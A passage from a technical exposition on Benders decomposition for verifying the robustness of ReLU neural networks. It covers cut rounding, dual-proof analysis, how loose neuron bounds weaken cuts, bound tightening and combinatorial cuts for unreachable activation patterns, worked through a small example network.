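If the exact minimum margin matters, a solver can round a cut without setting η ≤ 0. Mixed-integer rounding allows a continuous variable on the left-hand side if it can't be negative. In the small network the relaxation has already proved η ≥ −0.5, so t = η + 0.5 is such a variable. The cut from (0, 0) becomes

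t/2 + y1 + y2 ≥ 1.5.

The procedure rounds the constant up to 2 and divides the coefficient of t by the constant's fractional part, 0.5. This gives t + y1 + y2 ≥ 2, or η ≥ 1.5 − (y1 + y2). The same steps turn the cut from (1, 1) into η ≥ −1.5 + (y1 + y2). Adding the two new cuts gives η ≥ 0 even when the binaries are fractional, whereas the original cuts gave a bound of −0.5. A second round that starts from η ≥ 0 raises the bound to 0.25, which proves robustness.

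The open-source solver SCIP has this built in. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2021), its Benders framework first tries to turn each optimality cut into a flow cover cut, a related type of inequality. It then tries mixed-integer rounding, which is on by default, and finally tries to tighten the coefficients. If a step succeeds, the new inequality replaces the old one. The new inequality can be weaker at individual patterns. For example, at (0, 0), the rounded cut above gives 1.5, whereas the original gave 2.5.

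Fang and colleagues recover integrality by splitting on a binary variable. They look for an inequality that holds when the variable is 0 and when it is 1, but need not hold in between. In the small network, all the inequalities from a split on y1 still leave a bound of −0.5, because the branch y1 = 1 has that bound. Splitting on y2 as well raises the bound to 0.5. On difficult facility-location and network-interdiction problems, their cuts shrank the final search tree by up to a factor of ten.

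### How solvers learn from dual proofs

General mixed-integer solvers derive very similar inequalities during branch-and-bound, whether or not the user asks for Benders decomposition. They do this through dual-proof analysis. When the relaxation at a node is infeasible, its dual supplies multipliers that prove the infeasibility. The solver uses these multipliers as weights to sum the program's original constraints, leaving out the restrictions that branching imposed. The resulting inequality is valid throughout the search tree, but no point in that node satisfies it. Witzig, Berthold and Heinz (2019), in *A Status Report on Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Nonlinear Programming*, call such constraints a special case of Benders cuts.

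Solvers treat a node the same way when its bound is too high to improve on the best solution found so far, but they also include the requirement that the objective be at least as good as that solution's. For a verifier, the corresponding requirement is m ≤ 0. At a node where the solver has fixed every binary, the sum is the inequality Σ w_j·d_j ≥ v(ȳ), except that some continuous variables may remain in it. The solver can remove them by replacing each one with whichever of its limits makes the inequality easiest to satisfy. Witzig, Berthold and Heinz (2016), in *Experiments with Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming*, suggest eliminating the continuous variables, along with coefficient tightening and mixed-integer rounding, to make these constraints more useful.

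A verifier's constraints never go out of date, because their objective threshold is fixed at zero. In general optimisation, a constraint based on an old solution becomes weaker relative to what the solver needs each time it finds a better solution. Witzig and colleagues delete such constraints once the old objective value is sufficiently worse than the new one, which in their experiments meant 5% worse.

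Before any rounding, a dual-proof constraint is redundant in the linear relaxation for the same reason as an optimality cut. Borst, Eifler and Gleixner (2024), in *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis*, state that these constraints don't strengthen the relaxation, and keep them out of it. The solver uses them for propagation instead. At each new node, it adds up each variable's largest possible contribution to a constraint, which takes a few additions rather than solving a linear program. If the total is too small to satisfy the constraint, the solver discards the node. If the constraint can't be satisfied without one variable's contribution, the solver fixes that variable.

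Borst and colleagues tested dual-proof analysis in SCIP on 132 general benchmark problems, with three random seeds each. In a version of SCIP that avoids rounding errors, it reduced the running time by 13.4% and the number of nodes by 17.7%. In the ordinary floating-point version, with cutting planes and several other features switched off, the reductions were 36.5% and 67.1%. In earlier experiments by Witzig and colleagues, dual-proof analysis alone was about 17% slower on one standard test set than conflict-graph analysis, which traces the chain of deductions that led to a dead end. Using both was about 2% faster than conflict-graph analysis alone, and 17% faster on problems selected for having many infeasible nodes. None of these test sets was designed for neural network verification. SCIP now includes dual-proof analysis in the source file *conflict_dualproofanalysis.c*, by Berthold,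 Witzig and Borst.

Dual-proof analysis sums the constraints in a single step, without rounding them first. Mexi and colleagues strengthen individual constraints before summing, whenever a deduction depended on a variable being an integer. They show that without this strengthening, the sum may not yield a contradiction, as happens with the two unrounded cuts of the small network. With their method, SCIP ran faster, needed fewer nodes and solved more problems in their tests.

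Rounding steps are also easy to check independently. The certificate format that Borst and colleagues use has one rule for adding constraints and another for rounding them. The rounding rule requires every continuous variable to have a coefficient of zero, and a Benders cut with η eliminated meets that condition. For the small network, the derivation adds constraints to get y1 + y2 ≥ 1.25 and −y1 − y2 ≥ −1.75, then rounds the constants up to 2 and −1. Adding the rounded inequalities gives the contradiction 0 ≥ 1.

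## How loose neuron bounds weaken the cuts

Each penalty in an optimality cut is a multiplier times a neuron bound. The verifier calculates that bound before the search and usually overestimates it. The cut remains valid, but the overestimate makes the penalty larger, so the cut proves a positive margin for fewer patterns.

The simplified cut generated at a reachable pattern ȳ still equals v(ȳ) at ȳ when the neuron bounds are looser. Looser bounds change only the right-hand sides of the constraints, so the cut's multipliers remain dual-feasible. They also remain optimal for ȳ, because the neuron bounds do not affect the subproblem's minimum at a reachable pattern.

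Looser bounds lower the cut's value at patterns other than ȳ. Switching off a neuron that is active in ȳ now lowers it by an extra μ_j times the increase in |l_j|, and switching on an inactive one lowers it by an extra λ_j times the increase in u_j. Switching a neuron whose multiplier is zero causes no extra reduction. The true value v(y) stays the same at every reachable pattern, so the cut moves further below it.

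### The small network with bounds of ±4

Suppose the verifier had proved only that both pre-activations of the small network lie between −4 and 4, when they really lie between −2 and 2. The cuts from (1, 1) and (0, 0) become

η ≥ 0.5 − 4·(1 − y1) − 4·(1 − y2) and η ≥ 2.5 − 4·y1 − 4·y2.

| Pattern (y1, y2) | v(y) | Larger cut value, bounds ±2 | Larger cut value, bounds ±4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
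| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| (0, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The master problem's minimum is now −1.5, so the solver has to continue. Solving the subproblem at (1, 0) gives the cut η ≥ 0.5 − 4·(1 − y1) − 4·y2. Its right-hand side equals 0.5 at (1, 0) but −7.5 at (0, 1), so the solver needs a fourth linear program and ends up solving one for every pattern.

A much smaller error would have had the same effect. If the bounds are ±B, with B at least 2, the better of the two original cuts gives 2.5 − B at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two-cut proof therefore works only while B is below 2.5, so it fails once the bounds are overestimated by 25%.

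Loose bounds also weaken the linear relaxation. Its upper limit on each output becomes h_j ≤ (a_j + B)/2, so h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + B ≤ 1 + B, and the relaxed minimum is 1.5 − B. With B = 4, the minimum falls from −0.5 to −2.5. Branch-and-bound then needs seven linear programs instead of five, because neither branch of the first split has a positive bound.

### From an optimality cut to a no-good cut

In the earlier example of 20 unstable neurons, v(ȳ) was 2.5, every penalty was 1, and one cut settled 211 patterns. If all the neuron bounds double, every penalty becomes 2 and the cut settles only ȳ and the 20 patterns that differ from it in one neuron, 21 in total. If the bounds grow to 2.5 times their original size, the cut settles only ȳ.

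At that point the cut is no stronger than a no-good cut, which the solver could have generated without multipliers because it requires only that v(ȳ) be positive. Rounding doesn't restore the lost strength. With bounds of ±4 and η ≤ 0, the cut from (0, 0) becomes y1 + y2 ≥ 0.625, whose right-hand side rounds up to 1, so it excludes only (0, 0). With bounds of ±2, the same steps gave y1 + y2 ≥ 2, which excludes three patterns.

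Zero multipliers limit how much loose bounds weaken the cut. If 8 of the 20 neurons have a multiplier of zero, the cut still settles 2^8 = 256 patterns, however loose the bounds are. It then acts like a no-good cut for the partial assignment that fixes the states of the other 12 neurons.

### Why depth makes the bounds looser

Interval arithmetic is exact in the first hidden layer, because each input can vary independently. From the second layer on, each neuron's inputs are the outputs of earlier neurons, which depend on one another. In the small network, h1 and h2 can each reach 2. If another neuron added them, interval arithmetic would give it an upper bound of 4, but the sum never exceeds 2 because no input makes both outputs large at once.

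The bounds loosen further with each layer because interval arithmetic computes them from the already inflated bounds of the layer before. Suppose every output in a layer lies between 0 and R, and a neuron in the next layer has positive weights that add up to 3 and negative weights that add up to −3. Interval arithmetic puts its pre-activation between −3R and 3R, and its output between 0 and 3R. Five such layers multiply the upper bound by 243. An output could reach that bound only if, in every layer at once, every positively weighted input were at its maximum and every negatively weighted input were zero.

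Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, describe exponential growth of neuron bounds with depth as typical of interval arithmetic. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) also notes that passing weak bounds from layer to layer produces ever larger overestimates. Nothing in a Benders cut offsets this growth, because the multiplier doesn't shrink when the bound is loose.

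### Tightening the bounds

Better bound propagation removes most of the excess. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) compares five methods on digit classifiers from the verification competition's benchmarks. CROWN uses linear bound propagation, and α-CROWN improves its linear bounds by gradient descent. The last two of the five methods minimise and maximise each pre-activation with a mixed-integer program that keeps the binary variables of the earlier neurons.

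| Method | Average range, u − l | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,028 | 634 |
| CROWN | 96 | 302 |
| α-CROWN | 54 | 269 |
| Mixed-integer tightening over all earlier layers | 12.9 | 102 |
| Mixed-integer tightening over a few layers at a time | 12.4 | 102 |

The networks had about 756 hidden neurons on average. The tighter bounds would help a Benders solver by reducing the number of binary variables in the master problem to about a sixth. They would also make the average range about 160 times narrower, which would shrink the penalties of the neurons that remained unstable.

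The last method solves smaller programs because it includes only the nearest layers and relies on existing bounds for the rest. In principle this loses information, but the method did slightly better, probably because each program had a 30-second limit and the smaller ones got further in that time. Even so, it used 512 processor threads and took up to a minute per layer. It also stops working on a neuron once it has proved that the neuron is stable. This does not hurt a Benders solver, since a stable neuron has no penalty.

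Optimisation-based bound tightening takes less computation if the binaries are relaxed, which leaves only linear programs to solve, but the resulting bounds are weaker, though still valid. According to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, this version requires two linear programs per hidden neuron and scales badly to deep and large networks. *DCEmbed* (2026) uses it as a baseline, working through the hidden layers in order so that each layer can use the improved bounds from earlier layers. Zhao and colleagues point out that no method based on relaxed ReLUs, including α-CROWN, can produce tighter bounds than this one, so tightening them further requires keeping the binaries.

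Whether further tightening is worthwhile depends on the network. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, trained 96 digit classifiers and compared bounds from linear programs with bounds from mixed-integer programs. The two were very similar. In the worst case, a network with ten hidden layers, the linear-programming bound was twice as large as the mixed-integer bound. However, the relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer.

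Badilla and colleagues then gave each set of bounds to a solver, along with a third set from a formula even cruder than interval arithmetic. The solver proved optimality on the most problems within an hour when it used the mixed-integer bounds, but it came within 1% of the optimum more often with the linear-programming bounds. On shallow networks the crude bounds worked about as well as the others, and on the deepest networks the mixed-integer bounds were best. The hour didn't include the time spent tightening the bounds, which favours the bounds that take longer to compute.

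Badilla and colleagues recommend linear programming as a rule of thumb. They also suggest combining methods, with crude bounds in the first layers, linear programs in the middle and mixed-integer programs in the deepest layers. Zhao and colleagues' results support mixed-integer tightening more strongly, since it produced ranges about four times narrower than α-CROWN's. Badilla and colleagues had regularised and pruned their networks, which may explain part of the difference.

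Plate and colleagues measured the effect of linear-programming bounds on 1,080 small networks, with one to ten hidden layers, trained to imitate three mathematical functions. Compared with interval arithmetic, these bounds reduced the average range to 0.54 of its size and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. Solving time fell to 0.57 of its previous value on problems that the solver finished with either set of bounds. Both ratios are geometric means. The tighter bounds didn't substantially increase the number of problems solved within the five-minute limit. In one network with ten hidden layers, they shrank the last layer's ranges by a factor of about 100, but the ranges still grew exponentially with depth.

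#### Rescaling the neurons

A smaller bound doesn't always mean a smaller penalty. Plate and colleagues also reduce the bounds by rescaling neurons. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged, but shrinks the neuron's bounds if c is below 1. In the ten-layer network, rescaling reduced the hidden layers' bounds about as much as linear programming did.

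Rescaling a neuron to shrink its bounds can't strengthen a Benders cut. Suppose we multiply the neuron's incoming weights and bias by a factor c between 0 and 1, and divide its outgoing weights by c to compensate. The bound |l_j| shrinks to c·|l_j|, but the margin becomes more sensitive to the neuron's output, so the multiplier μ_j grows to μ_j/c. Their product, the penalty in the cut, stays the same. A smaller bound helps only if it is closer to the range the neuron can reach.

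#### Using the sign of the margin

A verifier can get tighter bounds by adding the condition m ≤ 0 to the tightening problems, since only inputs that meet it matter. In the small network, with the original bounds of ±2, the condition means h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5. The relaxation allows at most h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + x1, so x1 must be at least 0.5. Since x2 lies between −1 and 1, both a1 and a2 must be at least −0.5, up from the original lower bound of −2.

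With l_j = −0.5 and u_j = 2, the relaxation's upper line becomes h_j ≤ 0.4 + 0.8·a_j. Adding the two lines gives

h1 + h2 ≤ 0.8 + 1.6·x1 ≤ 2.4.

This contradicts h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5, so the network is robust. One round of tightening proved this without branching, but at two linear programs per neuron it took more work than the two original cuts. The new bounds, and any cuts that use them, hold only for inputs with a margin of zero or less.

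#### Updating old cuts

Better bounds also improve existing cuts. The multipliers stay dual-feasible when a bound improves, so a solver can store them and recompute the coefficients without solving another linear program. Replacing 4 with 2 in the weak cuts above restores the two-cut proof. A solver can also recompute cuts using bounds tightened by branching, within the branch where those bounds hold.

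#### Changing the network

Developers can also train networks to have smaller bounds. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to do this, such as penalising large weights, large neuron bounds or the gap of the linear relaxation. For networks that are already trained, it proposes making nearly stable neurons fully stable and merging similar ones. On a chemical engineering problem, this reduced computing time by 40% to 50%.

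The simplified network only approximates the original, so a robustness proof for it doesn't automatically apply to the original. Li and colleagues show that the original is also robust if no class score differs by more than τ between the two networks on the allowed inputs and the simplified network's margin is always above 2τ.

### Constraints that use the neuron's inputs

The big-M constraints are weak even when the neuron bounds are exact, because they depend only on a neuron's pre-activation and not on which inputs produced it. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, a neuron adds up n inputs, each between −γ and γ, where n is even. If half the inputs are at γ and the other half at −γ, the sum is zero and so is the output. The big-M relaxation allows an output of γ·n/2 there, which is 39.2 for 784 pixels that can each change by 0.1.

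Their remedy is a family of inequalities, one for each set S of the neuron's inputs. Let w_i be the weight on input x_i and b the neuron's constant. Let L_i be the end of the input's range at which w_i·x_i is smallest, and U_i the end at which it is largest. Then

h ≤ Σ_{i in S} w_i·(x_i − L_i·(1 − y)) + (b + Σ_{i not in S} w_i·U_i)·y.

The inequality holds for both values of y. If y = 1, the right-hand side is the pre-activation with every input outside S replaced by the value that maximises it, so it can't be less than the true output. If y = 0, the right-hand side is a sum of nonnegative terms w_i·(x_i − L_i), and the true output is zero. The big-M constraints are the two extremes of the family. An empty S gives h ≤ u·y, and a set containing every input gives h ≤ a + |l|·(1 − y), where l and u are the interval-arithmetic bounds. Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, the whole family gives the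 tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron over a box of inputs.

For the small network, let S contain only x2. The first neuron has weights 1 and 1, so its inequality is

h1 ≤ (x2 + 1 − y1) + y1 = 1 + x2.

The second has weights 1 and −1, which gives

h2 ≤ (−x2 + 1 − y2) + y2 = 1 − x2.

The binaries cancel in both inequalities. Adding the two gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so η ≥ 0.5 for every pattern, with no penalties. The relaxation alone now proves robustness. Bounds of ±4 on the neurons would make no difference, because these two inequalities depend only on the ranges of x1 and x2.

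The cancellation follows from the general formula for the coefficient of y, which is b, plus w_i·L_i for each input in S, plus w_i·U_i for each input outside it. The coefficient is u when S is empty and l when S contains every input. For other sets it lies in between and may be close to zero. If a dual solution puts its weight on a constraint with a near-zero coefficient, the resulting cut has a small coefficient for that neuron, even if l and u are both large.

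A neuron with n inputs has 2^n of these inequalities, but a solver can find the most violated one in time proportional to n. The solver takes a solution of the relaxation and puts input i into S if w_i·x_i is less than w_i·(L_i·(1 − y) + U_i·y). At the small network's relaxed optimum, x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and y1 = y2 = 0.75. For the first neuron, the right-hand side of this test is 0.5, so S contains x2 but not x1, and the most violated inequality is h1 ≤ 1 + x2. The relaxed optimum has h1 = 1.5, which violates this inequality by 0.5. For the second neuron, the most violated inequality is h2 ≤ 1 − x2.

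Anderson and colleagues tested the method on 100 robustness problems for a small digit classifier. Adding the inequalities as needed reduced the mean solving time from 1,233 seconds to 174. With big-M constraints and its default cuts, the solver left 79 of the 100 problems unfinished after 30 minutes. These 2018 results come from a single thread and an old version of the Gurobi solver, so they are weak evidence of the speed-up today.

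The partition-based article offers a compromise formulation that divides a neuron's inputs into groups, and the number of groups controls its strength. A single group is equivalent to big-M, and one group per input gives the tightest relaxation of the neuron.

Depth remains a problem for all of these formulations. In the first hidden layer, L_i and U_i are limits on the network's inputs, which are known exactly. In later layers, they come from the bounds on earlier neurons. If those bounds are loose, the stronger inequalities are loose as well.

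### A grid encoding with the same bounds

Li and colleagues describe their encoding of piecewise-linear activations as free of big-M bounds. It places grid points at the ends of each linear piece and writes the pre-activation and the output as weighted averages of the values at those points. A ReLU has two pieces, so the grid points are l, 0 and u. With non-negative weights θ0, θ1 and θ2 that add up to 1, the encoding is

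a = l·θ0 + u·θ2 and h = u·θ2,

together with θ2 ≤ y and θ0 ≤ 1 − y, which force the average to use only one piece.

Solving for the weights gives θ2 = h/u and θ0 = (h − a)/|l|. The two conditions on y then become

h ≤ u·y and h ≤ a + |l|·(1 − y).

The requirements θ2 ≥ 0 and θ0 ≥ 0 become h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a. Together with the constraints from θ2 ≤ y and θ0 ≤ 1 − y, these are the four big-M constraints. The remaining requirement, θ1 ≥ 0, is redundant because it follows from θ2 ≤ y and θ0 ≤ 1 − y.

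The neuron bounds still appear as the end points of the grid. The proof that the encoding is exact requires the grid to cover every value the neuron can reach, so the end points must be valid bounds. In the constraint θ2 ≤ y, the coefficient of the binary is not a bound, but the constraint's multiplier in a Benders cut is u times the old λ_j. The penalty is therefore the same as before, and loose bounds weaken the cut just as much.

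The encoding saves binaries for activations with many pieces, because the number per neuron grows only with the logarithm of the number of pieces. For ReLU networks, the reported reduction from 192 binaries to 96 is relative to an encoding with two binaries per neuron, while the standard big-M formulation needs only one. The speed-ups in Li and colleagues' Benders experiments come from conflict cuts, which exclude patterns that no input can produce.

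### Binarized networks

Big-M constraints cause a similar problem in binarized networks, whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose hidden neurons output one of two values. A neuron switches on when its weighted sum reaches a threshold. The constraint that enforces this must not restrict the sum when the neuron is off, so it contains the lowest sum that any inputs to the neuron could produce. As in a ReLU network, this bound can be far below any sum that actually occurs in the network.

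Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, strengthen the formulation one layer at a time. For each neuron, they look for the highest and lowest weighted sums that the known restrictions on the previous layer allow. If the sum can't cross the threshold, they fix the neuron's binary variable. They then examine pairs of neurons in the same layer. If two neurons can't both be on, for example, they add y_i + y_k ≤ 1. Each check is a small integer program that covers a single layer and contains no big-M constraints.

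The tests of the method covered nine digit classifiers with two to four hidden layers, using ten images per network and several limits on the total change to the pixels. The relaxation gap in the table is the difference between the relaxed optimum and the best solution found, as a percentage of the largest lead that any pattern in the last hidden layer could give a rival class. Times and node counts are geometric means over 445 problems, each with a one-hour limit.

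| Formulation | Gap, smallest network | Gap, largest network | Time (s) | Nodes | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M | 116% | 180% | 212 | 9,228 | 376 |
| With single-neuron inequalities | 116% | 180% | 259 | 9,501 | 370 |
| With fixed neurons | 33% | 109% | 41 | 78 | 388 |
| With fixed neurons and pairs | 18% | 14% | 26 | 7 | 431 |

The single-neuron inequalities, the binarized counterpart of those by Anderson and colleagues, didn't help here. The larger network, with four hidden layers, gained most from the restrictions on pairs, which carry information from one layer to the next.

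The full method also helped when each pixel could change independently, as in the box of inputs used for ReLU networks. On the one network tested this way, which had three hidden layers, the average change per pixel that the solver could prove safe rose from 0.026 with the plain formulation to 0.032 with the full method. Fixing neurons without the pairs gave 0.025.

Kim and Luedtke solved the full integer program without Benders decomposition. But their inequalities contain only binary variables, so a master problem could include them unchanged, and no neuron bound appears in their coefficients.

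## Activation patterns that no input can produce

A solver builds an optimality cut from an optimal dual solution of the subproblem, and that solution exists only if some allowed input produces the activation pattern. The master problem contains only binaries and cuts, not the network's inputs, so its minimum often falls on a pattern that no allowed input produces. The subproblem for that pattern is infeasible, so the solver can't get an optimality cut from it.

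Unreachable patterns can far outnumber reachable ones. In a network with two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a straight line in the input plane. Twenty lines divide a plane into at most 211 regions, and the pattern is the same throughout each region. Twenty such neurons therefore have at most 211 reachable patterns out of more than a million, leaving aside inputs exactly on a line.

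All four patterns of the small network are reachable, but restricting x1 to between 0.5 and 1 changes that. The pattern (0, 0) requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, and adding these gives 2·x1 ≤ 0, which is now impossible. The pre-activations range from −0.5 to 2, so the cut from (1, 1) becomes

η ≥ 0.5 − 0.5·(1 − y1) − 0.5·(1 − y2).

The cut's right-hand side is −0.5 at (0, 0) and 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The master problem's minimum is at the unreachable pattern, so the solver examines it next.

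### Farkas' lemma and the feasibility cut

Every infeasible linear program has a short proof of its infeasibility. By Farkas' lemma, A·z ≥ b has no solution exactly when there are non-negative multipliers p, called a Farkas certificate, with p·A = 0 and p·b > 0. Adding up the constraints with these weights gives 0 ≥ p·b, which is false, so no z can satisfy them all.

A certificate may need very few constraints. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) has an example with a single input x between 0 and 1 and the output ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(½ − x). The output cannot reach 1.1, because the first ReLU is at most 1 and the second is at least 0. Combining these bounds with the requirement that the output be at least 1.1 gives the contradiction 1.1 ≤ 1, without branching on either neuron.

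In the subproblem, only the right-hand sides b depend on the pattern. A certificate for ȳ therefore satisfies p·A = 0 for every other pattern as well, and every reachable pattern must satisfy 0 ≥ p·b. Let C be the sum of the contributions that don't involve the binaries. Then the condition is

Σ λ_j·u_j·y_j + Σ μ_j·|l_j|·(1 − y_j) ≥ C.

This inequality is the feasibility cut, which every reachable pattern satisfies and ȳ violates. It has the same terms as an optimality cut except for η, because the left-hand sides of the constraints cancel instead of adding up to the margin.

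For (0, 0) in the small network, h_j ≥ a_j and h_j ≤ 2·y_j together give a1 + a2 ≤ 2·y1 + 2·y2. Since a1 + a2 = 2·x1 is at least 1, the cut is

y1 + y2 ≥ 0.5.

This rounds up to y1 + y2 ≥ 1, which excludes (0, 0) and nothing else.

Adding any positive multiple of the certificate to dual-feasible multipliers gives new dual-feasible multipliers with a higher bound at ȳ. The bound can grow without limit in this direction, which is called a ray. The set of dual-feasible multipliers has finitely many extreme rays, and Franco and colleagues include one feasibility cut for each in their full master problem.

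### Loose bounds that rounding can't repair

Loose neuron bounds do not weaken the rounded cut in this example. If the verifier had proved only the looser bound u_j = 4, the cut would be y1 + y2 ≥ 0.25, and its right-hand side would still round up to 1.

The bounds matter when a pattern needs more activation than one neuron can supply. Suppose a neuron in the second layer has the pre-activation a4 = h1 + h2 + h3 − 3, with l4 = −3. If it is active, the three outputs must add up to at least 3. A pattern with neuron 4 active and the other three inactive is therefore impossible, and its feasibility cut is

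u·(y1 + y2 + y3) + 3·(1 − y4) ≥ 3,

where u is the upper bound of the first three neurons. With y4 = 1 and u = 2, this gives y1 + y2 + y3 ≥ 1.5, so at least two of them must be active. With u = 4, it gives y1 + y2 + y3 ≥ 0.75, so one is enough. If the true maximum is 2, the three patterns with a single active neuron are just as impossible as before, but the looser cut allows them. The solver has to rule them out separately.

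### Capping the multipliers

In *On Hybrid Quantum and Classical Computing Algorithms for Mixed-Integer Programming*, Chang, Jones and colleagues (2020) handle infeasible subproblems by putting an upper limit on every dual multiplier, which keeps the dual bounded. Franco and colleagues use the same method for ReLU verification.

Capping the multipliers amounts to allowing violations of the constraints at a price. If p̄_i is the cap on the multiplier of constraint i, the capped dual belongs to the problem

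minimise c·z + Σ p̄_i·s_i subject to A·z + s ≥ b and s ≥ 0,

in which s_i is the amount by which z violates constraint i. This problem always has a solution, because large enough violations satisfy any constraint. The capped multipliers are still dual-feasible, so they give a valid optimality cut for every pattern, reachable or not. The caps only have to be high enough that some dual-feasible multipliers remain.

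The size of the cap strongly affects the cut. The table shows the result for (0, 0) in the restricted network when every inequality has the same cap. When several dual solutions are optimal, the table uses the one with the smallest λ_j.

| Cap | Cut | Value at (0, 0) | Value at (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | η ≥ 2.5 − 2·(y1 + y2) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | η ≥ 5 − 7·(y1 + y2) | 5 | −2 |
| 500 | η ≥ 252.5 − 502·(y1 + y2) | 252.5 | −249.5 |

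With a cap of 1, the solver can set both outputs to 0.5 instead of 0. The violations add a penalty of 1 and the margin falls by 1, so the total stays at 2.5. With a cap of 5, it is better to violate x1 ≥ 0.5 by setting x1 = 0, which adds a penalty of 2.5.

The lowest cap gives the most useful cut. Together with the cut from (1, 1), it proves a margin of at least 0.5 for every pattern after two linear programs. The rounded feasibility cut excludes (0, 0) but leaves the bound at 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the solver needs four linear programs. A cap of 500 is no better than the feasibility cut here. Its high bound at (0, 0) doesn't help, because a verifier needs only a positive bound, and its large penalties make the cut useless for the other patterns.

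But if the cap is too low, the bound may not be positive even at the pattern that produced it, and the master problem could return the same pattern again. The solver then has to raise the cap or add the Farkas cut instead.

Franco and colleagues used caps of 500 in simulations and 5 in their comparison of simulated and quantum annealing. They warn that setting the caps arbitrarily high may create many unnecessary cuts and cause numerical instability. They leave the search for better values to future work.

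Chang and colleagues also use the caps to detect infeasibility. If any multiplier reaches its cap, they treat the solution as a ray and add a feasibility cut, which requires the cut's right-hand side to be at most zero. This is reliable only if the caps are high enough. With a cap of 1, the rule would turn the first cut in the table into y1 + y2 ≥ 1.25 and exclude (1, 0), which is reachable. This mistake matters if the verifier must compute the exact minimum, but not if it only needs the sign of the margin, because the inequality can exclude a reachable pattern only if that pattern's margin is positive. Franco and colleagues also describe the rule, but their final algorithm stores every cut as an optimality cut.

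Evidence from other applications is mixed. In *On the selection of Benders' cuts*, Fischetti, Salvagnin and Zanette (2010) tested a version that limits the sum of the multipliers and adjusts the limit during the run. On 20 network design problems that needed only feasibility cuts, it took 1,918 seconds on average, compared with 80 for the standard method. It also generated about three times as many cuts. On 30 network expansion problems, it was roughly 2 to 20 times faster than the standard method, depending on the group of problems.

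### Combinatorial Benders cuts

A Farkas certificate also identifies the neuron states that conflict. They belong to the neurons whose constraints have a nonzero multiplier. Any pattern that agrees with ȳ on all of these neurons gives the feasibility cut the same value as ȳ does, so it is impossible too. A combinatorial Benders cut keeps only this information. If S is the set of conflicting neurons and d_j = 1 again marks a change from ȳ, the cut is

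Σ_{j in S} d_j ≥ 1.

This is a no-good cut for a partial assignment, with no multipliers or neuron bounds. Codato and Fischetti (2006), in *Combinatorial Benders' Cuts for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, developed such cuts for programs with big-M constraints and stressed that the cuts don't depend on the big-M values. On two classes of hard problems, their reformulation was some orders of magnitude faster to solve than the original model. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes verifiers that run on graphics processors and infer similar cuts from branches they have already verified.

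For a given certificate, the Farkas cut excludes every pattern that the combinatorial cut excludes, and may exclude more. In the example with three neurons feeding a fourth, the Farkas cut with u = 2 excludes four patterns, while the combinatorial cut excludes one. The combinatorial cut has an advantage when the binaries are fractional. In the restricted small network, it directly gives y1 + y2 ≥ 1 whatever the neuron bounds, whereas the unrounded Farkas cut gives a lower bound of 0.5 or 0.25.

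The cut is also stronger if the conflict is small. With k unstable neurons, it excludes 2^(k − |S|) patterns, so removing one neuron from S doubles that number. A solver therefore looks for a minimal infeasible subsystem, which is an infeasible set of constraints that becomes feasible if any one of them is dropped. Fischetti and colleagues explain that these subsystems correspond to the corners of the polyhedron of Farkas certificates scaled so that p·b = 1. Solving one linear program finds a corner, but finding the smallest subsystem is NP-hard.

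### Why few inputs mean small conflicts

Li and colleagues prove a limit, which depends on the number of inputs, on the size of the conflict. For an unreachable pattern, their algorithm goes through the hidden layers in order until it reaches the earliest infeasible layer, the first whose states no input can produce together with those of the earlier layers.

The states of the earlier layers are possible by themselves, so a non-empty, convex region R of inputs produces them. Within R, the earlier layers compute a linear function, so each pre-activation in the infeasible layer is also linear in the inputs. Each neuron's state in that layer therefore restricts the input to a half-space. The pattern is impossible because no input lies in R and all of these half-spaces.

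By Helly's theorem (1923), if finitely many convex sets in n-dimensional space have no common point, then some n + 1 or fewer of them already have none. Here the sets are R and the half-spaces, and n is the number of inputs. So if the layer's neuron states conflict, some n + 1 or fewer of them already do, however wide the layer is. The number can be smaller if the layer's pre-activations vary in fewer than n directions within R.

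To find such a conflict, the algorithm starts with every neuron in the layer and tries removing each in turn. If the remaining states still conflict within R, it leaves that neuron out. Each test is a linear program in the input variables alone. The number of tests, including those that locate the layer, is at most the number of layers plus the number of neurons.

The conflict holds only within R. If a neuron in an earlier layer switches, the later pre-activations become different functions of the input and the same states may be compatible. Li and colleagues therefore add a guard, which counts the changed neurons in the earlier layers. In the notation used here, their cut becomes

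Σ_{j in S} d_j + Σ_{j in earlier layers} d_j ≥ 1.

It excludes a pattern only if the pattern matches both the conflict and the complete setting of all earlier layers.

The guard makes cuts from deeper layers much weaker. Li and colleagues tested a network with four inputs and three hidden layers of eight neurons. With four inputs, a conflict involves at most five neurons, so a cut from the first layer removes at least 2^19 = 524,288 of the 2^24 patterns. A cut from the second layer must also fix the eight neurons in the first, which lowers the guarantee to 2^11 = 2,048 patterns. A cut from the third layer must fix all sixteen earlier neurons and is guaranteed to remove only 2^3 = 8. Li and colleagues give 2^19 as the minimum for every layer, but it holds only for the first.

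### A bound on the number of failed patterns

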